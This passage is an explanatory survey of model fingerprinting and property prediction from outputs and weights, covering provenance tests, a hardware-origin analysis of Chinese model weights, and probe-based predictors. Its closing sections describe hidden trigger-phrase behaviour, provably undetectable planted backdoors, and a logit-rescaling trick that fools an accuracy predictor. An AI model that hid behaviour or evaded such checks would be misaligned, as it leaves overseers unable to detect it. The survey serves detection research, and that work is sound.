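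Han and colleagues tested SetPrint on LeaFBench, Shao and colleagues' benchmark. It covers seven model families: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and TinyLlama, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Each family has an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests), and all but TinyLlama also include the pretrained model it came from. These 13 models serve as references. Another 52 models from Hugging Face are fine-tuned, quantized, merged or distilled versions. The remaining 84 instances are the instruction-tuned models with unchanged weights but different system prompts, sampling settings, retrieved documents or simple disguises. Pairing the 13 references with all 149 instances gives 1,937 comparisons. The benchmark has no category for pruned models.

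| Method | Trained on labelled examples | AUC | Derived models detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | No | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | No | 0.721 | 32% |
| MET | No | 0.661 | 33% |
| Average reply embedding (SEF) | No | 0.581 | 28% |
| LLMmap | Yes | 0.632 | 25% |
| LLM DNA with a classifier | Yes | 0.806 | 29% |

The ZeroPrint figures come from a run by Han and colleagues. ZeroPrint's developers reported almost the same AUC and a detection rate of 37%. LLM DNA has a higher AUC than SetPrint but detects fewer derived models when false accusations have to be rare. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.979 on their own, easier test.

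Without centring, SetPrint's AUC fell to 0.755 and its detection rate to 33%. Han and colleagues also shuffled the suspect's changes so that they were no longer paired with the reference model's. Shuffling all 16 reduced the AUC to 0.494, about chance, while shuffling only among the four versions of the same coding problem reduced it to 0.746. The signal therefore comes mostly from how a model reacts to disturbances of a particular problem, and much less from which letters were swapped.

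### Weight comparisons that ignore changes of basis

A comparison of weights has to allow for parameter symmetries. HuRef, a method from 2024, multiplies weight matrices together so that the symmetries cancel, then computes the cosine between the products from two models. For an attention head, one such product is W_Q W_Kᵀ. Suppose a head has

W_Q = [1 0; 0 1], W_K = [2 1; 0 1]

where a semicolon separates rows. A thief can change the basis without affecting the output, which might give

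W_Q = [0 2; 1 0], W_K = [1 1; 1 0]

The cosine between the old and new W_Q is 0, so comparing them directly would suggest that the models are unrelated. But W_Q W_Kᵀ is [2 0; 1 1] in both cases, so the cosine between the products is 1. If further training changed the product to [2.1 0; 0.9 1], the cosine would still be 0.999.

HuRef also multiplies feed-forward matrices together, which cancels any reordering of the hidden neurons. For models whose query heads share keys and values, Shao and colleagues copied the shared key and value heads to match the number of query heads.

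The Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF) is a simpler method that takes the standard deviation of the attention matrices in each layer and correlates the resulting profile with another model's. Like other layer statistics, the profile is sensitive to rescaling, so a thief could distort it without changing the model's outputs by doubling W_Q and halving W_K in only some layers.

### A statistical test of independence

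A high cosine alone doesn't show how often unrelated models would score as high. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison into a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the two lists of weights are statistically independent, as they are when the models started from separate random initialisations. Such models count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs.

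The test uses permutation symmetry instead of removing it. Standard initialisation favours no particular order of the hidden neurons, and common training algorithms treat all neurons alike, so the reference model was equally likely to end up with its neurons in any other order. The tester makes T copies of the reference with randomly reordered neurons and measures how similar the original and each copy are to the suspect. If the models are independent, the original's rank among the copies is random. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of the reference, the original order matches it best. With 99 reordered copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

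A faster version needs no copies. It pairs each neuron in a layer of the reference with the most similar neuron in the suspect, choosing the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. It then tests whether the matching preserves the original order, using the Spearman rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of neurons and dᵢ is how many places neuron i has moved. With five neurons, of which the third and fourth swap places, Σ dᵢ² = 2 and r = 0.9. Independent models would produce a correlation at least that high about 4% of the time. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the p-values become extremely small. Fisher's method, the sum of logarithms that Lineup uses for conversation turns, combines the layers.

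Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the p-values were negligible for all 69. The related models included Llemma, which had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

They also compared the models' outputs by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B. The divergences are given as logarithms, so a more negative number means more similar outputs.

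| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related | Log divergence of outputs | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA 7B | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The first LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, behaves more like Llama 2 than any of Llama 2's descendants in the table do, so no threshold on the divergence could separate the related models from the unrelated ones.

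The guarantee depends only on how the reference model was trained, so an owner who knows that history can trust a low p-value without trusting the suspect model's developer. A high p-value is less informative, because a thief can reorder the neurons after fine-tuning and destroy the evidence.

Zhu and colleagues' second test works even if a model's hidden units have been reordered. In Llama-style feed-forward blocks, each hidden unit's gate and linear signal must move together. The tester matches the two models' neurons once by their gate activations and once by their linear signals. The two matchings agree if the suspect is a disguised copy, whatever order the thief chose, but are independent if the models are unrelated.

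This version's p-values have not been proven valid, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each feed-forward block of Vicuna in turn with a newly trained one, the test still linked the replacement to Llama 2. To check further for false positives, they trained two models with the same architecture and dataset but different random initial weights and data orders. Across four stages of training, the second test's lowest p-value was 0.027, which is not unusual for four tests.

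Because the second test works on single blocks, it can also trace pruning. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks became the smaller model's 28, and showed that the retained neurons came from throughout the original layer rather than from its first part.

Neither test can distinguish a model's parent from its sibling, because models that share an ancestor are also dependent. They also can't detect distillation into newly initialized weights. The second test linked DistilGPT2 to GPT-2, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³, but imitation alone wouldn't produce that result, so DistilGPT2 must also have inherited weights from GPT-2.

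### Preferences that exist before training

The random starting weights also affect what a model outputs. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an untrained Llama-style model 10,000 sequences of random tokens. About 20% of the tokens in its vocabulary accounted for the top prediction on 80% of the inputs. These tokens varied with the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator.

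Training changes these preferences almost completely. The rank correlation across inputs between a token's probabilities before and after training is about 0.006. For a single token, this is indistinguishable from noise, because a rank correlation over 10,000 inputs has a random error of 0.007 to 0.01. Averaging over 400 independent tokens would reduce the error to 0.0005 or less, which would make 0.006 clear evidence of a correlation.

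SeedPrints uses this to test whether one model descends from another. The tester feeds both models the same random vectors in place of words and finds the output coordinates with the lowest average values in each. Unlikely tokens work better than likely ones because training raises the probability of correct tokens and disturbs the rest less. For each coordinate on both lists, the tester ranks the inputs by the coordinate's relative probability in each model and correlates the two rankings. A final test compares these correlations with ones from random numbers, and a p-value below 0.01 counts as descent.

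Tong and colleagues trained four small models on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The test linked each trained model to its own starting weights and not to those of the other three. HuRef, PDF and REEF, which compares hidden activations, missed the links. The test also recognised models after further training on children's stories or computer code.

One of their comparisons is weaker evidence against the older methods than it appears, because Tong and colleagues applied the same similarity threshold, 0.8, to every method. After the small model had trained on code, its HuRef similarity to its parent was 0.123, far below the threshold, but an unrelated model with the same training scored only 0.026. A threshold calibrated on unrelated models might have found the right parent. Code Llama is a similar case. Its HuRef similarity to Llama 2 was 0.337, which counted as a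 miss, but Zhu and colleagues' test on the same pair gave a p-value too small for the computer to store.

SeedPrints uses a model's outputs or last hidden layer, but it isn't a black-box method, because it feeds the model arbitrary vectors and needs the full list of output scores, while commercial interfaces accept text. A shared seed is also weaker evidence of copying than a matching human fingerprint is of identity, because two developers could happen to use the same architecture, software and seed. Their models could then start from identical weights, and a test of descent might link them although neither developer had copied anything.

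### Outputs and weights on the same benchmark

Shao and colleagues used LeaFBench to test eight methods that use different levels of access to the models. The Gradient method compares how the models' gradients respond to noise. TRAP uses the reference model's weights to find a strange-looking prompt that makes that model give a preset answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same answer.

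| Method | What it needs from the suspect | AUC, all pairs | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, quantized | AUC, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99% | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94% | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| REEF | Hidden activations | 0.896 | 63% | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.798 | 37% | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.818 |
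| TRAP | Text | 0.712 | 23% | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 |
| MET | Text | 0.654 | 36% | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.632 | 25% | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 |
| SEF | Text | 0.581 | 28% | 0.542 | 0.534 | 0.578 |

The comparison somewhat favors the weight-based methods, because 84 of the 149 instances have exactly the same weights as an instruction-tuned reference. The columns for modified models avoid this problem, and the gap there is just as wide. MET does no better than chance on fine-tuned models. Nearly all the errors of PDF and HuRef came from the TinyLlama family, and both methods had an AUC of 1.000 for the 12 other references.

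Shao and colleagues also report accuracies of 82% to 89% for the text-based methods. These are close to the roughly 86% that a test would score by always answering "unrelated", because only about 279 of the 1,937 pairs are within a family.

TRAP performed much better with instruction-tuned reference models, where its AUC was between 0.776 and 0.889, than with pretrained ones, where it was between 0.504 and 0.707. Pretrained models' replies ramble, so they have fewer stable features, and their instruction-tuned descendants answer quite differently. With the pretrained Gemma 2 as the reference, LLMmap's AUC was 0.257, meaning it usually rated unrelated models as closer than related ones.

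All nine quantized models in the benchmark are copies of instruction-tuned models. When the reference is a pretrained model, the suspect has been both instruction-tuned and quantized, so the low scores in the quantization column don't show that quantization alone hides a model's origin.

LeaFBench doesn't measure how well any method detects distillation either. PDF and HuRef scored 1.000 on its seven distilled models, but the benchmark labels those models by the weights the student started from. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the correct answer is Qwen, not the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. PDF and HuRef couldn't identify the teacher because they compare weights, and the student inherits none from it. Only the student's outputs could reveal the teacher, although a resemblance between their outputs could also come from shared training data.

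Outputs can be enough when the suspect is close to an instruction-tuned reference or when the tester needs only a shortlist, but they aren't enough for an accusation. If a tester used SetPrint to screen 10 derived models and 1,000 unrelated ones at a 1% false-positive rate, then on the LeaFBench figures the tester would find four of the derived models and wrongly flag ten unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues' first test would still have found every related pair in their study with a threshold of one in a million.

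Text-based methods can also be slow. TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds on a set of four models, while PDF and REEF took less than 50. Newer methods try to find probes whose responses survive changes to the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues consider random or hand-written prompts too fragile, so in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* they exploit models' tendency to follow instructions planted in their input. In *DuFFin*, Yan, Tang and colleagues combine trigger prompts with knowledge questions and report accurate results on fine-tuned, quantized and safety-trained variants of four base models.

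### What the starting weights reveal about the hardware

Weights can also contain information about how a developer made a model, even when no other model was involved. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined the published weights of models from Chinese companies and found that six models released by four companies since April 2026 match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies match Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

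The inference starts from the way a chip generates random weights. It divides the work among many threads that run in parallel, and the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, notes that the whole finding rests on this thread count. In a simplified version, each thread has its own stream of random numbers, and the threads take turns filling in the weights. Let thread a produce a₁, a₂ and so on. With three threads, the first six weights are

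a₁, b₁, c₁, a₂, b₂, c₂

With four threads and the same seed, they are

a₁, b₁, c₁, d₁, a₂, b₂

The arrays agree at first and then diverge, so the starting weights identify the seed and the number of threads together. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. Unemployment Labs recovered such traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced them.

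A search that large will find some good matches by luck. The best of N random candidates lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, which is 7.7 for 6 trillion candidates. Unemployment Labs puts it at about 8. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. Even a very weak trace can produce values that high because models have so many weights. For example, a correlation of 0.001 across 2.5 billion weights is 50 standard deviations from zero.

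| Model | Company | Matching chips | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 148 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | 152 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | 152 |

Unemployment Labs reproduced the matches for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips. It also checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results agreed with the disclosures every time. The only alternative explanation it found was specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. It ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

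The method can also trace derived models. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as Kimi K3, so it may be K3 with further training. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches a B200 or B300.

The method can't always identify the exact chip. The H800, which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI said they used for earlier models, leaves the same fingerprint as the H100 SXM and the H200. The evidence also doesn't establish where the Blackwell chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke export rules.

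The fingerprint also concerns only the chips that generated the starting weights. Unemployment Labs describes the six models as "Blackwell-trained" in its main findings, but acknowledges elsewhere that the fingerprint supports this inference without proving it. Its estimate that each training run used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months also assumes that the models were trained on the same type of chip that generated their starting weights. This assumption is reasonable because developers normally start and train a model on the same cluster. But generating starting weights takes very little computing compared with training, so a company could in principle have done it on a few Blackwell chips and trained the model on another type.

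## Predicting a network's properties from outputs and from weights

A fingerprint can also serve as input to a second network, called a predictor, that estimates some property of the first. The researcher starts with a collection of trained networks and knows the property for each one, such as its test accuracy, the task it learned or the reward it earns. After training on this collection, the predictor C estimates the property of a new network f from its responses to k probes:

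ŷ = C(f(p₁), …, f(p_k))

Predicting a property of a network is useful when the tester has no labelled test data, or when measuring the property directly would be slow. C can take the weights as input instead of the outputs, usually through an architecture that accounts for parameter symmetries.

For accuracy, researchers mostly report Kendall's τ, which measures how well the predictor ranks networks. It is the share of pairs of networks that the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.90 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order.

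### Scoring a policy by a few of its actions

Harb and colleagues designed the Policy Evaluation Network to predict a policy's return, the total reward it collects in an episode. The network feeds the policy n made-up situations, called probing states, and joins the resulting actions into one list. If the policy chooses among several actions, the list contains the probability of each. A predictor uses the list to assign probabilities to equal intervals that cover the range of possible returns. The estimated return is the average of the interval midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. For example, four intervals between 0 and 100 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 give an estimate of 60.

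The probing states start as random noise. Because every step from probing state to prediction is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust the states, along with the predictor's weights, to elicit informative actions.

For a linear policy, probing is equivalent to reading the weights. Suppose the policy's action in state s is θᵀs. Probing it in states s₁, …, sₙ gives θᵀs₁, …, θᵀsₙ. A predictor that takes θ as input computes the same numbers in its first layer if that layer has n units with incoming weights s₁, …, sₙ. With θ = (2, −1) and the states (1, 0) and (1, 1), both methods give 2 and 1. The equivalence doesn't extend to policies with hidden layers, where a flattened list of weights grows with the network while the fingerprint stays the same size.

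A trained predictor can also improve policies. Harb and colleagues changed a policy's weights to raise its predicted return, without running it in the environment to compute each change, and obtained policies better than any in the training data. This method requires changing the weights, so it is not black-box. It can also produce policies unlike any in the training data, for which the prediction may be wrong, so Harb and colleagues suggest improving several policies in parallel and limiting the number of changes.

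Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, alternated between training the predictor and improving the policy. They compared the predictor to a teacher who learns which questions to ask and how to score the answers. In one experiment, the policy was a classifier of handwritten digits that never received the correct labels and learned only from the predictor. It reached 82.5% accuracy with 10 probes and 87% with 50. The probes began as noise, but some came to look like digits.

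Their most surprising result was that they could copy a near-optimal policy for a simulated robot from its actions in just three learned states for Swimmer and five for the one-legged Hopper. An action has two components for Swimmer and three for Hopper, so the copies needed 6 numbers for Swimmer and 15 for Hopper.

This is consistent with the theorem that requires 2q + 1 probes for a network with q parameters, because the theorem covers every possible weight setting, while the copying experiment only has to reproduce good behaviour in one simple environment. In their main experiments, Faccio and colleagues used 200 probing states. The learned predictor also worked across architectures. After training on neural-network policies, it could guide a linear policy to a return competitive with that of the best policy in its training data.

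### Six ways to represent a recurrent network

*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* presents the first direct comparison of probing and weight-based methods on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. Herrmann and colleagues trained two sets of 1,000 small LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and saved each one at nine points in training.

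Each network in one set learned one of 216 formal languages, whose strings are made of runs of four letters. These languages resemble those in the paper's proof that adaptive probing can need exponentially fewer probes. Each network in the other set learned to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a random angle specific to that network, reading each image as a sequence of 49 tiles.

Six encoders each compressed a network into 16 numbers. Another network, the emulator, was trained to reproduce the original network's outputs from those numbers. The table shows the emulation loss (lower is better) on networks not used for training. DWSNet is an architecture that ignores the order of hidden neurons.

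| Encoder | What it uses | Formal languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | Weights | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | Weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer over neurons | Weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | Weights | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | Outputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probing | Outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Both probing methods beat every weight encoder on both sets. Adaptive probing had the lowest loss on formal languages. Its 95% confidence interval (0.008 to 0.022) slightly overlaps that of fixed probing (0.019 to 0.029) because some training runs failed to find good probes. But only adaptive probing let the emulator produce correct strings about as often as the original networks did. The successful encoders learned to spell out strings from the tested network's language, a strategy much like the one in the paper's proof. Adaptive probing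 had no advantage on the digits.

The emulation loss somewhat favours probing, because it measures how well the emulator reproduces outputs. It can also be a misleading measure of what an encoder has learned. On the digits, the transformer encoder extracted almost nothing useful, but its emulator apparently learned to recognise digits at any angle, so it classified them accurately even when the network it was imitating did not.

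Herrmann and colleagues also used the encoders to predict specific properties. Probing was best at identifying the task, meaning the language or the angle of rotation. DWSNet gave the most consistent results for the digit networks' accuracy, generalization gap (the difference between performance on training data and on new data) and number of training steps. For training steps, this may be because weights keep changing after the outputs have largely settled.

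### Learning the probes with a shared generator

Learned probes can be less accurate than random ones. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, compared the two on small networks that each store one clothing image from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The probes are coordinates, and a predictor classifies the clothing from each network's outputs. With 128 probes, learned coordinates gave 80.8% accuracy and random ones gave 85.6%.

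They attribute this to overfitting. When gradient descent can adjust every probe separately, it finds probes that suit the training networks too closely. Their method, ProbeGen, makes each probe from a short learned code zᵢ with a generator G that all the probes share:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

The generator is a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them. Such a stack can't express more than a single linear layer could, but earlier research found that gradient descent tends towards simpler solutions when it trains a stack. For image probes, the layers are convolutional, which makes neighbouring pixels vary together. Adding nonlinear functions to the generator increased overfitting and lowered performance.

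The next table compares ProbeGen with probes learned separately. CIFAR-10-WP is a collection of image classifiers with varied architectures, and the predictor has to rank them by accuracy.

| Probes | Fashion-MNIST, separate | Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen | CIFAR-10-WP τ, separate | CIFAR-10-WP τ, ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.6% | 80.5% | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 32 | 76.4% | 84.4% | 0.884 | 0.930 |
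| 64 | 78.4% | 86.1% | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| 128 | 80.8% | 87.7% | 0.889 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10-WP, 16 ProbeGen probes did better than 128 separate ones, and using more than 16 barely helped. Much of the signal there is the classifier's confidence. More accurate classifiers gave sharper probabilities on the probes, and a predictor that received only the entropy of each response, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, still reached a τ of 0.877. Someone could exploit this to deceive the predictor. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by 2 leaves its labels and accuracy unchanged but makes it look less confident, so a predictor that relies on entropy would probably underestimate its accuracy.

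### Outputs, weights and hidden activations compared

HiddenProbe, which Sarangi and colleagues developed alongside their identification theorems, records the responses of every hidden neuron, as well as the final outputs, to each of 128 learned probes. It processes each hidden layer's neurons as an unordered set, because their order is arbitrary, but keeps the order of the final outputs.

The table gives Kendall's τ for predicting test accuracy. The first five collections contain small convolutional classifiers, and the last two contain small transformers. "Best from weights" is the highest score of any method that uses no probes.

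| Networks | Best from weights | ProbeGen (outputs) | HiddenProbe (outputs and hidden activations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10-GS | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10-WP | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| MNIST transformers | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| AG News transformers | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

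Outputs alone have their largest lead on CIFAR-10-WP, where the architectures vary. Neural Graphs, which represents a network as a graph of connected neurons, scored 0.885 there, but that version also used 128 probes. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that probing copes better with changes of architecture. This fits the rest of the table, since ProbeGen's lead is much smaller on CIFAR-10-GS, where all the networks have the same layout. Networks with different architectures all take in images and return class scores, even though their weights don't correspond.

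ProbeGen scored lower than the best weight-based method on SVHN and the transformers. On SVHN, only one weight-based method beat it, the version of Zhou and colleagues' equivariant network that treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable. The others scored between 0.809 and 0.872, slightly below ProbeGen. Sarangi and colleagues don't explain why outputs do worse on these collections.

HiddenProbe has the highest score in every row, although its lead on the AG News transformers is no larger than the standard error. The proposed explanation is that hidden activations determine a network's function with fewer probes. In a test on a tiny stack of two attention layers, nine probes were enough to reconstruct the function almost exactly from hidden activations, compared with about 31 from final outputs. In single runs on the prediction tasks, HiddenProbe generally matched or beat ProbeGen with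 half as many probes.

Hidden activations also simply provide more data. For the small sine networks that store colour pictures, they raise the record for 128 probes from 384 numbers to 8,576. When the predictor had to name what a stored picture shows, the extra data made little difference:

| Pictures stored | Best from weights | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
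| Fashion-MNIST | 80.8% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 63.4% | 56.3% | 60.6% |

Outputs have an advantage in this task because the network's response at a coordinate is the picture's colour at that point. ProbeGen's 128 probes sample at most 16% of an MNIST picture's 784 pixels, and Kahana and colleagues note that a person can often recognise the digit from them. The predictor is therefore close to an ordinary image classifier working from a partial picture. A weight-based method must infer the picture from the weights, but one such method beat both probing methods on the augmented CIFAR-10 collection.

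### Small networks, copied figures and closed interfaces

The networks in these tests are tiny. The greyscale classifiers have about 5,000 parameters each, and the transformers have two blocks. Kahana and colleagues point out that learning probes means running several networks at once and computing gradients through them, which takes about as much computing power as training one of them. They leave open how to do this for large models on a limited budget.

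Sarangi and colleagues copied most of the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, but ran ProbeGen themselves on the collections where nobody had tested it. They tried 27 training settings each for ProbeGen and HiddenProbe, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between a copied figure and a new one could come from tuning as much as from the method.

Researchers cannot learn probes on a closed service, because they need the weights to compute the gradient, which measures how a small change to a probe would alter the network's response. After training, however, the probes are fixed inputs, and Kahana and colleagues note that a tester can send them to a model through its interface and make a prediction from the outputs. A researcher could therefore learn the probes on open models and use them on closed ones.

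Predicting a network's properties from its outputs works only if the interface accepts the probes and returns the kind of output the predictor expects. Most of HiddenProbe's probes for image transformers are sequences of arbitrary token vectors, which a public interface wouldn't accept. Like any comparison of raw outputs, the method requires all the models to use the same classes in the same order. The tested model must also resemble the models used to train the predictor.

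With random probes, the researcher trains only the predictor, which requires the network's recorded outputs but not its gradients. On the Fashion-MNIST networks, random probes came within about two percentage points of ProbeGen. For models that cannot be differentiated, or would take too much computation to differentiate, Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning the probes by trial and error with reinforcement learning methods.

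### Probing a single weight matrix

ProbeX, the method in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, falls between output probing and weight-based analysis. It takes one weight matrix X from inside a model and multiplies it by learned vectors u₁, …, u_r, as if the matrix were a complete network. The responses are then combined into a summary of the model:

e = Σₗ Mₗ ρ(Vᵀ Xᵀ uₗ)

V is a learned matrix that shortens every response, ρ is the ReLU function, and Mₗ is a small learned matrix for probe l. A final layer turns e into a prediction. ProbeX requires access to the weights, but it has far fewer parameters than a predictor that takes every entry of X as input. For one task on vision transformers, it has 2.3 million, compared with 59 million for a linear predictor on all of X.

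Reordering the hidden neurons changes the responses of an inner matrix, so ProbeX loses the invariance of output probing. The method therefore works within a model tree, where neurons stay in the same order.

Horwitz and colleagues showed that a shared starting point matters by training 1,000 small classifiers, each on 25 of 50 possible classes. They then used a linear predictor to identify each model's classes from its weights. The predictor was right 84.4% of the time for the 500 models that shared a starting point, which had been trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). For the 500 that started from separate random weights, it was right 50.2% of the time, which is about chance. Adding models from other trees to the predictor's training data reduced accuracy on the original tree. ProbeX therefore uses a separate predictor for each tree. A new tree requires a new predictor, which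 takes less than ten minutes to train on a small GPU.

Within known trees, ProbeX works on much larger models than those in the HiddenProbe tests. On 4,000 image classifiers, each fine-tuned on 50 of 100 classes, it determined whether a given class was in a model's training data with 70.5% to 88.5% accuracy, depending on the tree. Horwitz and colleagues also fine-tuned 10,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on a few pictures each, and trained ProbeX to match weights with text descriptions. When choosing among 30 classes absent from its own training data, ProbeX matched a model to the right description 89.8% of the time. With 150 such classes, this fell to 50.5%.

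Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, show that these probes can fail to distinguish different matrices. When there are fewer probes than matrix inputs, some changes to the matrix don't affect any response. For example, the one-row matrices (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give 1 on the probe (1, 0), because the probe multiplies the second entry by 0. Multiplying each response by the transpose of its matrix gives (1, 0) and (1, 5), which distinguishes the two.

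Their method, MVProbe, combines four views of the matrix. It multiplies probes by X, by its transpose Xᵀ, and by the products XXᵀ and XᵀX, which contain the similarities between rows and between columns. The table shows the accuracy on the same four trees of fine-tuned image classifiers:

| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
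| ProbeX with four times as many probes | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| MVProbe, multiplication by X only | 90.4% | 89.1% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| MVProbe, all four views | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

The extra views help on every tree but account for only part of the improvement. With only one view, MVProbe beats the enlarged ProbeX on three of the four trees, so some of the gain must come from how it processes the responses. In Heo and colleagues' results, quadrupling the number of probes raised ProbeX's accuracy on ResNet by 5.6 percentage points, although they write that more probes alone don't improve it.

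The four views reduce ambiguity but do not eliminate it. For a 768 × 768 matrix, 128 probes in each view yield 393,216 numbers, fewer than the matrix's 589,824 entries, so some different matrices must still give identical responses. The improvement can be large. On Stable Diffusion models fine-tuned on 1,000 classes, with only five models per class, ProbeX predicted the correct class 35.8% of the time and MVProbe 97.9%.

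## What output fingerprints miss

Two models can respond identically to every probe but behave differently on other inputs, or differ internally in ways that appear only when someone modifies them. A provider may also have arranged for the responses to match.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs. If a tester draws n probes at random, the chance that none of them triggers the misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is 10,000, that chance is 99%.

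| Inputs affected | Missed by 1,000 probes | Missed by 10,000 | Missed by 1,000,000 | Probes for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically never | Practically never | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically never | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | 3,000,000 |

A one-in-a-million behaviour can still matter, because a service that handles 100 million requests a day would show it about 100 times a day. If 10,000 random probes fail to trigger a behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of a random probe triggering it is below about 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

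Even that limit applies only to inputs like the probes. If a behaviour depends on one exact phrase, p is nearly zero for any set of prompts a tester would think to use, but someone who knows the phrase can trigger the behaviour every time. The narrow hat functions that fit between a ReLU network's probes are a small example of the same problem.

Testers are more likely to find a behaviour they fear if they aim probes at it. They can also extrapolate from the prompts they test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt, they estimate the probability of an unwanted response, even when it is too low for the response to appear in a few samples. The highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts, which allowed them to make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But extrapolation could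 miss a behaviour triggered by one phrase, because that behaviour may not affect the probabilities for prompts without the phrase.

An inspector with the weights of two versions can compare the files and immediately detect any change, including one that affects a single input in a million. The comparison doesn't show what the change does, but the inspector can use gradients to search for inputs that cause a particular behaviour, which is much more efficient than guessing. The search can still fail. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do this quickly for every network.

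### Planted behaviour

Better probes don't always reveal behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can add a hidden behaviour to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even by querying both. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption.

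This general result covers only queries, so somebody who reads the weights might still be able to detect the alteration. For some simple learning methods, the paper also proves that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. That proof doesn't cover the usual training of deep networks, but it does show that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor in general.

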